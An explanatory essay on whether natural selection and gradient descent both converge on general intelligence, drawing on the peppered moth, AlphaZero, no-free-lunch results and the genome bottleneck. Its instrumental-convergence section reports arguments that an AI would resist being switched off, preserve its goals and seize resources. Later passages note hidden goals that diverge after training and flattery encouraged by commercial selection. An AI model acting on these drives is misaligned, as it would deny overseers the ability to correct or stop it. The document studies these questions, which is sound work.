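# Whether evolution and machine learning converge on general intelligence

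## Two kinds of search, and what it would mean for them to converge

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave offspring become more common. The abilities of present AI systems come largely from gradient descent, a training procedure that makes many small corrections to the numbers inside a neural network. Both are searches, because each moves through a vast range of possible designs and tends to end up at ones that do well by some measure. They seem to share little else, since natural selection works on populations of living things over thousands or millions of generations, while gradient descent runs on a computer for weeks or months. Researchers disagree about whether such different searches should arrive at the same kind of mind, and the answer affects how much anyone can infer about AI from humans.

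### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they do so. When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring usually spread, though in unusual cases two variants hold each other in balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the conditions and the objections to them.

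The peppered moth is a small, well-measured example. In Britain it has a pale speckled form and a dark form, which differ in a single gene. Dark moths became common in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the bark where the moths rest by day, and they have dwindled since about 1970 as the bark has grown cleaner. The usual explanation is that birds eat whichever moths they can see. The biologist Michael Majerus tested this by releasing 4,864 moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge. He placed them on branches at night and checked four hours after sunrise which had gone. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 9% lower than a pale one's, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 16%. Majerus saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths.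 Over the same six years, the share of dark moths in the local wild population fell from 12% to 1%.

So one gene varies, the birds do the scoring, and the copies of the gene that go forward are those inside moths that live long enough to breed. The arithmetic of a single round is short. Let *d* be the share of dark moths, *p* the share of the dark version among all copies of the gene, and *s* the fraction by which dark moths fall behind pale ones in leaving offspring. One copy of the dark version is enough to make a moth dark, so the standard equations for selection on one gene reduce to

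*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sd*)

where *p*′ is the value of *p* in the next generation. From the speed of the decline, Cook and colleagues put *s* at somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 per generation. Take 0.2, and start with 12% dark moths. If the moths mate at random, *p* is then about 6.2%, and a generation later it is about 5.1%, which brings the dark moths down to just under 10% of the population.

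The birds are just looking for food, and nobody works out which colour would be best. But if the same round of selection is repeated very many times, with mutations supplying new variants, it can produce complex organs. Darwin's example was the eye, which could have begun as a patch of light-sensitive cells and improved in small steps.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The input is the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a small image. Two intermediate layers of 16 units each combine these values and feed ten output units, one per digit. The network chooses the digit whose unit has the highest value. It has 13,002 parameters, which all start at random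 values, so its first answers are effectively random too.

Training then goes round a loop. First comes the score. For an image of a 3, the ideal output is 1 on the unit for 3 and 0 on the other nine. The training program takes the difference between each actual output and its ideal value, squares it and adds up the squares. The average of this sum over tens of thousands of labelled images is the *cost*, a single number for how badly the network does. Next, the program computes the *gradient* of the cost, which is a list of 13,002 numbers, one for each parameter, giving how steeply the cost would rise if that parameter went up a little. Finally it shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the cost:

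new parameters = old parameters − *η* × gradient

The constant *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the loop begins again.

Suppose a model has only one parameter, *w*, and its cost is (*w* − 3)², which is lowest when *w* is 3. Suppose also that *w* starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the procedure raises *w* by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, and *w* moves to 1.08. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and *w* settles towards 3. A real network's cost has many valleys, and the one in which training ends depends partly on the random starting point.

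Compare this with the moths. Gradient descent needs no population and produces no casualties; there is one network, and all its parameters vary at once. The score comes from a cost function that engineers chose, whereas the moths' score changed when the factories stopped burning so much coal. And from the death of a moth nothing follows about which change would have saved it, while the gradient gives a direction and a size of correction for every parameter. (Averaged over enough random trials, mutation and selection can approximate the same downhill path, at least under simplifying assumptions.)

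People compare the two searches partly because no one writes the result of either. *Why does gradient descent matter?* emphasizes this point. The page, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that engineers write and understand the code that adjusts the numbers making up an AI, but that very little is known about how those numbers produce its behavior. An engineer may therefore understand the training code well and know little about the trained network, just as someone may understand natural selection and know little about the brain.

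### General intelligence

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including ones the system was not selected or trained for. It is a matter of degree. Humans dive deeper than whales and fly faster than falcons, using machines that their ancestors never had reason to build. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It) recommends judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. It gives the example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual errands, but Beth can get to places she has never been and plan around a traffic jam. Mice can also learn, for instance to master a maze, but people learn a wider range of things and combine them better.

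Chess programs show the same gradation in machines. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* recounts that the program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Such programs judge a position by features that human experts worked out by hand, such as the safety of the king. Those features don't help with any other game, and Deep Blue could not even play draughts.

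Google's AI company DeepMind followed AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, with a more general system called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) took the method devised for Go, removed the parts that relied on Go's symmetries, and applied it to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and the rules of the game, then plays against itself, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its estimates match how the games turn out and its suggestions match the moves that a deeper search prefers. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and it lost none of the 100 games in a match against it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and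 Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) extended the approach to Atari video games with MuZero, a system that learns its own model of how a game works.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go, so their general method produced narrow systems. Natural selection is also a general method. It has produced organisms as different as falcons, bacteria and moths, but nearly all of its products are specialists. The comparison between evolution and AI therefore depends on whether a search produces a system that is itself general, as selection did at least once.

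General intelligence here means whatever distinguishes people from mice or chimpanzees, not IQ, which measures differences among people. No one has a settled theory of what that distinction consists of. General intelligence also has limits. People find walking far easier to learn than calculus, though calculus is the simpler task by most objective measures, and no human plays chess as well as the best programs.

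### Instrumental convergence

The word "convergence" entered this debate mainly through an argument about goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He used the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then play no chess, and a reason to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) gives the version most relevant to intelligence, which is that the robot should try to improve its algorithms if better ones would improve its chess. Omohundro applies the same logic to companies, insect hives and biological minds.

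The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. His thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Short summaries often omit cognitive enhancement. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, for example, mentions only self-preservation, goal preservation, and resource acquisition. But the idea that becoming smarter is useful for almost any purpose was there from the start, in both Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's.

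Bostrom also limited this claim. Thinking takes time and energy, so an agent may do better with less of it if it has good advice or faces no problem that needs much thought. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about means, and Bostrom defended a separate thesis about ends. According to this orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A highly intelligent agent might, for example, care only about the digits of pi. Together, the two theses predict that very different agents would want knowledge and resources, but for different purposes.

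### Ability, mechanism and goals

Birds and bats evolved flight separately. This is *convergence of ability*, in which two searches produce systems that can do similar things. There is much less *convergence of mechanism*, which would require the systems to do those things in a similar way. A bird's wing is a surface of feathers fixed to the arm and a much-reduced hand, while a bat's is a sheet of skin stretched between very long fingers. *Convergence of goals*, in which the systems pursue similar ends, is a separate matter, because being able to fly doesn't determine what an animal uses flight for. A bat may fly to hunt insects and a hummingbird to visit flowers.

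For minds, the mechanism is the internal algorithm, and how similar two algorithms look depends on how closely one inspects them. The same is true of wings, since both kinds get their lift from moving air but are built differently. AlphaZero and Stockfish both play superb chess, and both look ahead through possible moves. But Stockfish examined some 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand, using its network to select the most promising ones. AlphaZero also independently discovered the twelve openings most popular among human players. This is a striking convergence in behavior, but it is weaker evidence of convergence in mechanism, because the rules of chess make the same openings good for every player.

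Most disputes on this subject confuse two of the three. Some people conclude that because an AI system reasons as well as a person, it must reason in the same way or will come to care about the same things. Others conclude that a neural network cannot match a brain because it is built nothing like one. Even Omohundro (2009) makes a jump of this kind. *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the year before, claims that almost all sufficiently powerful AI systems, whether built with neural networks or genetic algorithms, will converge on one *architecture*, that of a rational agent with an explicit statement of its own preferences. This claim about mechanism needs more support than the observation that rationality is useful.

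People hold three views on whether the two searches converge. The first is that general intelligence is useful for almost any goal, because very different tasks share many subtasks, so any sufficiently powerful search should find it. The second is that the range of possible minds is so large, and the two searches are biased toward such different parts of it, that we should expect them to produce different minds even where the abilities match. The third is that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm that runs within each lifetime, so the proper counterpart to training an AI is a person's lifetime learning, not evolution. The researcher Steven Byrnes defends this view in a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a question on the forum LessWrong.

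## The case that both reach general intelligence because it serves almost any goal

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and other computer scientists proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out a general ability that helps with almost any goal. They show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks, with every task counted equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for questions with two possible answers, every learner is right on average 50% of the time on cases it has not yet seen.

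### The no-free-lunch theorem

The proof needs only counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that the rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it does to 0.

Most people would guess 0. The learner has not seen 16 of the inputs, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ different rules fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of these rules turn 0 into 0, another 19¹⁵ turn it into 1, and so on up to 18. In general, with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit, and a fraction 1/*k* of them give any particular answer for an input not yet seen. If all rules are equally likely, the observations carry no information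 about the next case. For example, the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9. It looks contrived, but under that assumption it is as likely as "leave the number alone".

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to evolution. They imagine an infinite population in which each creature is born with one fixed rule. Every day the creatures face a number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. Suppose the fourth number is 0. If the original population held every possible rule in equal proportions, one survivor in 19 gets through, the same rate as random guessing, so three days of selection don't improve their odds on the fourth. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't help either, because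 one can treat each task as a single observation and repeat the count.

Some researchers infer from the no free lunch theorem that general intelligence is a mistaken idea. Lattimore and Hutter noted in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that people often use the theorem to argue against general-purpose algorithms and for work on specific domains. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a recent version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They regard humans as specialists too, pointing out that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history but is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary chess programs. They conclude that tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry should be handled by separate AI systems.

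### Why real tasks escape it

The theorem depends on giving every task equal weight, but the tasks that animals, people and AI systems face are a very unusual selection. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, illustrates this with a school test that contains questions like 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. Correct arithmetic earns points on this test, but the set of all possible tasks also includes a test that takes away a point for every correct answer, and over the whole set the two tests cancel out. In real life, situations that reward correct arithmetic are much more common than situations that punish it.

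Compression tests also show that real data are unusual. Suppose someone picks a long string of ones and zeros at random. The chance that any program at least ten digits shorter than the string could print it is at most about 1 in 500, so a dataset picked evenly from all possible ones would almost certainly be incompressible. But real datasets compress well. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to encode the labels of image collections and of tables of figures, the result was far shorter than a plain list of the labels, even counting the space needed to store the network.

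They then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into small pictures, and gave them to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks still fitted the true labels more readily than random ones, and Goldblum and colleagues proved that much of this success would carry over to new cases. Airline delays and photographs must therefore have some regularity in common, although the experiment does not show that it is a shared subtask.

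Goldfeder and colleagues partly agree, saying that training one system on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But it does harm when the tasks compete for the network's capacity or require opposite changes to its parameters. So the dispute is more about how much real tasks have in common than about the theorem. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter argued more bluntly that the theorem's assumption would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience.

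### The argument from shared subtasks

tailcalled's essay starts from the overlap between tasks. If every goal needed its own algorithm, general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. But real problems break down into parts, and the same parts keep turning up. Earning money, for instance, is a step in a great many plans. tailcalled extends instrumental convergence from goals like this one to algorithms. Convolution, which looks for the same small pattern at every position in an image, is useful for nearly all visual tasks because of the way light interacts with the world. On this view a single fact explains why agents with different goals seek the same resources and why one mind can pursue many different goals.

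With evolution included, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Real tasks share subtasks.
2. Methods for those shared subtasks help with most goals.
3. A search that rewards success on many tasks favours such methods.
4. Evolution and machine learning are both searches of this kind.
5. So both reach general intelligence.

Most of tailcalled's essay is about the first two premises and what they imply for AI research. Tailcalled mentions evolution only briefly, as another process that could distil complex algorithms from common tasks.

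An example with invented numbers shows how the third premise is supposed to work. Suppose a search rewards success on 100 tasks, each made up of five subtasks drawn from a common set of 20. Each subtask then occurs in 25 tasks on average, so a better method for one subtask raises the score on more tasks than a trick that works for only one task. Sharing methods across tasks also means that 20 methods are enough, instead of 500. The advantage shrinks if the tasks overlap less.

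When gradient descent trains a network on a mixture of tasks, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for the separate tasks. Changes that help with many tasks therefore add up, while changes that help with some and hurt others partly cancel. Natural selection can also favor changes that help with many problems, even though it computes no gradient, because an animal uses one brain for all of them. A mutation that improves an animal's memory for places might help it find food, return to its nest and escape predators, all of which affect how many offspring it leaves.

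Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a related argument about both searches in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He thinks that questions such as what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something close to a single right answer. An animal or a network in training that has false beliefs makes bad predictions and does worse, so even a crude search will push systems towards the right answer. This supports convergence of ability, but Yudkowsky explicitly excludes goals. A system may have a goal that leads to good scores in every situation that arises during training and to something quite different elsewhere, and the search has no way to correct it.

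People most often dispute the fourth premise. Zack M. Davis presents the disagreement in *The Standard Analogy* (2024) as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir appeals to human evolution because it is the only known case in which an outer search produced a general intelligence. Simplicia objects that nobody could breed an animal that speaks perfect English, as language models do, and that training can give feedback on billions of examples, whereas evolution's only feedback is which genes survive. These large differences in speed and control matter a great deal to Davis's subject, which is whether training can give an AI the goals its makers intend. They matter less here, because a fast search with detailed feedback can still reward success on many tasks.

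### A simple core or many tricks

People who accept this argument disagree about what the two searches would find. Yudkowsky believes there is a "relatively simple core structure" that explains why complicated thinking machines work. Without it, he thinks, there would be only unrelated special-purpose solutions, and humans would never have walked on the Moon. He compares it to arithmetic. A system that practises enough sums eventually stops relying on a separate answer for each one and comes to reflect the rules of arithmetic. It is then very hard to make it treat 222 + 222 = 555 as a lone exception.

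The main evidence for a core is that human abilities extend far beyond what selection rewarded, a point Rob Bensinger stresses in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, though no ancestor left more children by being good at either. This would be surprising if evolution had supplied only separate solutions to the problems of ancestral life.

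Thane Ruthenis developed the idea further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), which treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis offers two analogies. The first, Turing-completeness, is meant to show that an important capability can be all-or-nothing. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a system that only just misses the requirement can never do some things that every Turing-complete system can. The second, probability theory, is meant to show that mathematics can leave only one correct way to do something. A few modest demands on consistent reasoning are enough to fix the rules of probability, so any two reasoners who meet those demands will use the same rules.

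From there Ruthenis argues that any agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so it cannot model that world completely and has to summarise. Summarising is possible because one can predict a ball's path without tracking its atoms, or reason about a market without following every trader. But each level of detail has different rules, and an agent cannot know in advance what the next level will be like, so it needs to be able to model anything and use the model to plan. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing. The person can work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable, without trial and error.

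The Turing-completeness analogy is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out, the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Any ordinary computer meets it, and so does Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that update according to one fixed rule. Meeting it does not make useful programs any easier to find. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence also needs a planning algorithm that can work with any new concept the system forms. The commenter thought that many animals probably have something like this, and that humans surpassed them because language and culture let humans accumulate better concepts.

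In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly answered LeCun's criticisms by saying that the brain is general in the Turing-machine sense, meaning that with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that Turing-completeness settles very little. But their point doesn't affect the argument from shared subtasks, because that argument doesn't require a mind that can handle every possible problem.

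Even if intelligence has no simple core, tailcalled argues, AI research would still reach generality "through accumulating tons of little tricks." tailcalled notes that ideal decision-making has a short formula, which is to choose the course of action with the highest expected value. But nobody can apply it directly, because that would mean comparing every possible course of action across every possible future. Real minds have to break problems into manageable pieces, which takes a lot of detailed knowledge about how the world works. The result is a large collection of complicated methods, each useful for a recurring problem.

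These versions imply different kinds of convergence. If there is a simple core, evolution and gradient descent should both find it, and human and artificial minds would share a mechanism as well as abilities. Abilities might also jump suddenly once the core is complete. If generality consists of many tricks, abilities should build up more gradually, and the two searches would arrive at similar methods where their tasks are similar but could differ widely elsewhere. The many-tricks version is safer because it assumes less. It can also account for astrophysics, since humans had modern brains for many thousands of years before anyone did it, which suggests that the ability owes much to accumulated knowledge.

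### Simplicity or shared subtasks?

Logan Zoellner, commenting on tailcalled's essay, agreed that general intelligence is possible but thought that the explanation was wrong. In Zoellner's view it is possible because the world is orderly, so that a learner which prefers simple hypotheses will usually do well. Zoellner's model is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that might be producing its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. (It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it.)

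Zoellner asks us to imagine looking for one algorithm that is good at both the board game Go and factoring large integers (finding smaller numbers that multiply to make them). The two tasks share no subgoals, and the algorithm runs on an abstract computer with no resources to acquire, so instrumental convergence does not apply. Yet an algorithm that favours simplicity should beat one that samples from all possible ways of playing Go and factoring numbers and keeps the best.

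tailcalled replied that a world without order is mostly just a world in which tasks have nothing in common. Within Go there is plenty of overlap. Every game begins from the same empty board, and patterns such as the "ladder", a running chase across the board, come up in many different positions. Factoring has no ladders, so the shared-subtask view predicts that people will use quite different algorithms for the two problems, which they do. Both benefit from plenty of computing power, however. tailcalled added that AIXI would probably do worse than a program that simply checked which of the two tasks it had and then ran the right method.

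That last point is correct but matters little, since someone must first discover both methods. In a related result about prediction, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, which like AIXI favours short programs, does substantially worse than a specialist only if the specialist's code already contains information about the data it will predict. AlphaZero shows in practice how much a general learner can discover for itself. It used a separate network for each game, so the games mainly shared a way of learning.

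Simplicity and shared subtasks do not always go together. Imagine a hundred puzzles that each have a short solution but are otherwise unrelated. A learner that tries short solutions first will do well at all of them, even though solving one does not help with the next. The vocabulary of a language, by contrast, is long and largely arbitrary, so a preference for simplicity does little to help anyone guess it, but a person who has learned it can use it for trading, courtship and law. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by measuring how short a description is for someone who already has certain information. The words "Text of Hamlet" are a complete description of the play for anyone who has a copy. Similarly, a learner needs only a short description to reuse a method it already has, however long the method took to find. If this is right, Zoellner has the more basic explanation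 and tailcalled describes a large part of how it works in practice. The first premise still holds, but how well a search generalises will also depend on its own simplicity bias, meaning its preference for simple solutions.

### A prediction about language models

Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. Ruthenis's belief in a core led to the argument, in a 2023 essay, that these models lack it and would not gain it by being made larger. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj. Ruthenis thinks it does this by putting the word into a template for variables that it has already learned. On this view, larger templates contain smaller ones, up to a very general one for mathematical reasoning, but a model can gain new templates only through further training. Ruthenis admitted that this would be hard to test,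 because a model with enough templates could handle almost any problem people thought to set. One piece of evidence was that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs.

By March 2025, in *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving the models would lead to general intelligence. The essay also predicted that letting them reason for longer would probably not solve mathematics, but added that if mathematics were solved, its other predictions might be wrong too.

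AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The absence of breakthroughs is therefore no longer evidence for Ruthenis's view, and the exception in *A Bear Case* has become hard to ignore. Ruthenis still thinks the models are not general, now arguing that their results in mathematics contain no really new concepts. This claim is narrower and harder to check. If it is wrong, gradient descent may already have found whatever core there is. If it is right, a very large stock of templates was enough to solve problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve, which fits the many-tricks version well.

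## The case that different searches produce different minds

Two searches could both reach general ability and still produce minds with little in common. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving team, pictures all possible intelligences as a large space in which animals, including humans, occupy one small cloud. He places language models elsewhere in the space and calls them humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence.

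The size of the space of possible minds is little evidence by itself that different searches will produce different minds, since two searches might end up in the same part of it. Karpathy's argument depends on how the searches differ.

### Substrate, learning rule and objective

Some of the differences are physical. A brain is living tissue, while a language model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's chatbots. The model learns by gradient descent. Karpathy writes three question marks for the brain's learning rule because nobody knows what it is. An animal also has a body and keeps learning all its life, whereas a standard language model starts every conversation from the same fixed parameters, processes some text and stops.

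Karpathy gives most weight to the objective, which he thinks determines where a system ends up if the search goes on long enough. Natural selection rewarded animals for surviving in a dangerous world and reproducing. He traces fear, disgust and status-seeking to that pressure, along with the large share of the brain that social animals devote to working out what others are thinking. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess what the problem-setter is looking for. Finally, companies test different versions on the public and keep the ones that bring users back, which favours flattery. Karpathy calls the whole process commercial evolution.

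A difference in material is weak evidence of a difference in ability. Karpathy suggests that language models may be to animals as planes are to birds, and planes and birds both fly despite being made of different materials. The objective matters more, but developers can change it. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) is describing what current training produces. He allows that further training might make the models more like animals, and that the two may differ mainly in where they started, but he thinks it equally possible that they will drift further apart for good.

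He also expects the abilities of language models to be more uneven than an animal's. He argues that an animal has to handle many tasks at once, often against opponents, and dies if it fails at any of them, while a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" faces no comparable penalty. This overstates how strict selection is. The dark moths in Majerus's garden were only about 9% less likely to survive the day than the pale ones. Selection also doesn't act on tasks that an animal never meets, which is why a falcon is helpless underwater.

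### Are humans general?

If selection only covers the tasks in an animal's way of life, human intelligence may be uneven too. Yann LeCun argued this on a podcast in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public quarrel that followed. LeCun said "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, where playing well means exploring a branching tree of moves and replies, and people have too little memory and speed to explore much of it.

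Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general, but feels general to people because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. People find complicated tasks such as walking easy because their ancestors' survival depended on them. The researchers conclude that there is no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to be good at the same things as people.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He does not claim that anyone has universal intelligence, and he accepts that a finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. Besides the point about Turing machines, he argued that although Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved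 for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and Hassabis are each right about something because they measure different things. LeCun compares how well people perform a given task with the best possible performance. Hassabis considers how far people's abilities extend beyond the tasks that selection rewarded, which is what general intelligence means here. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That claim is hard to reconcile with people's ability to design aircraft, unless the range is broad enough to include anything people manage to learn. But LeCun's observation still supports divergence, because what humans find easy and hard reflects their ancestry, and a system with a different history should have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

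In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Image classifiers, the programs that label photographs, are outwardly familiar but much less inwardly familiar. They usually give the label a person would, but a change too small for people to notice can make them give an absurd one. One group of researchers found that classifiers fooled in this way are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see.

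Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with the separate evolution of flight. Different equipment does much the same job but breaks down in different conditions. A ridiculous mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions are poor evidence that people lack it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from AI's. This claim is less secure, because a different design makes a different pattern of strengths likely but doesn't guarantee that any AI ability will remain below the human level.

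### The genome bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more mechanical reason for divergence, based on how much information each search can store. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) starts with the human genome, which has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and a lot of it is repetitive. The genome has to provide for the whole body, including a brain with roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording one bit about each connection would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

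A small animal's genome has room to list every connection in its nervous system. *A critique of pure learning* (2019) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming the two neurons that a connection joins takes about 17 bits, so the full list would fill roughly 15 kilobytes, and the worm's genome can hold about 25 megabytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is too small to list all the brain's connections, so it can only hold rules for growing a brain.

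Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. Suppose every couple has eight children, two of whom live to have children of their own. Even if the best two always survive, selection has picked out a quarter of the candidates, which adds 2 bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Many deaths are due to chance, so the true figure would be lower. At 2 bits a generation, the 300,000 or so generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated would have added about 75 kilobytes, which would have to cover every change in both body and brain. These numbers are only illustrative, but Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound on how much information selection can accumulate per generation. They also found that selection adds the most information for a given amount of variation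 in fitness when it acts weakly on each gene, as it tends to do with traits that depend on many genes of small effect.

Gradient descent has far more room to store information than evolution does. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the genome. Each batch of training text can adjust all of the parameters. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel divided a smaller Llama model's total storage by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on and got 0.07 bits per token. At that rate, a batch of a million tokens would contribute 70,000 bits. Storage is not the same as useful knowledge, so the comparison with evolution's 2 bits a generation is loose, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to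 change the conclusion.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the narrow channel makes natural selection favour simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. For example, early humans did better if others saw them as trustworthy. A complete guide to when one can safely lie would need more instructions than a few genes can carry, while a disposition to be a real friend is a simpler way to seem like one. Gradient descent also has some bias towards simplicity, but it has room for the guide because it can store enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns.

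Computer experiments give the general idea some support. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes a training method that connects an outer loop for evolution to an inner loop for learning through an artificial genome much smaller than the network it specifies. The results suggest that this bottleneck steers the network towards simple, reusable circuits that can adapt when the environment changes. The experiments address the mechanism but don't test the claim about friendship, which remains a plausible story about human ancestors.

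The bottleneck also complicates Yudkowsky's belief that both searches will find a simple core of intelligence. If compactness matters so much more in selection, then selection is more likely to find a compact core, and gradient descent can get further by accumulating tricks. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, in what they call a wild guess, that the language models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers of about four operations each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it must produce a token. Models that write out their reasoning can get past this limit by continuing from their earlier steps. Yudkowsky and Soares noted in August 2025 that newer models already seemed less shallow. Their guess is compatible with Yudkowsky's belief in a simple core if gradient descent reaches that core later than evolution did.

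Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that natural selection can try out whole new ways for genes to build an organism, while gradient descent sets the parameters of an architecture that stays fixed during training. Selection may therefore sometimes find deeper tricks. But engineers redesign the architecture between models, so the search that produces AI systems includes human inventors as well as gradient descent.

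A small genome can still encode a lot. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and Karpathy argues that it could not have learned this from scratch in that time. He told Patel that DNA must involve some "miraculous compression". But the genome's 750 megabytes limit only what an animal is born with. An adult human brain also contains decades of learning.

### The same abilities without the same values

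Despite these differences, Yudkowsky and Soares think the remaining gap in ability between AI and people will close sooner or later unless governments prevent it. Karpathy also told Patel that the shortcomings of AI agents were solvable, and guessed that fixing them would take about a decade. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI with human abilities would have human values.

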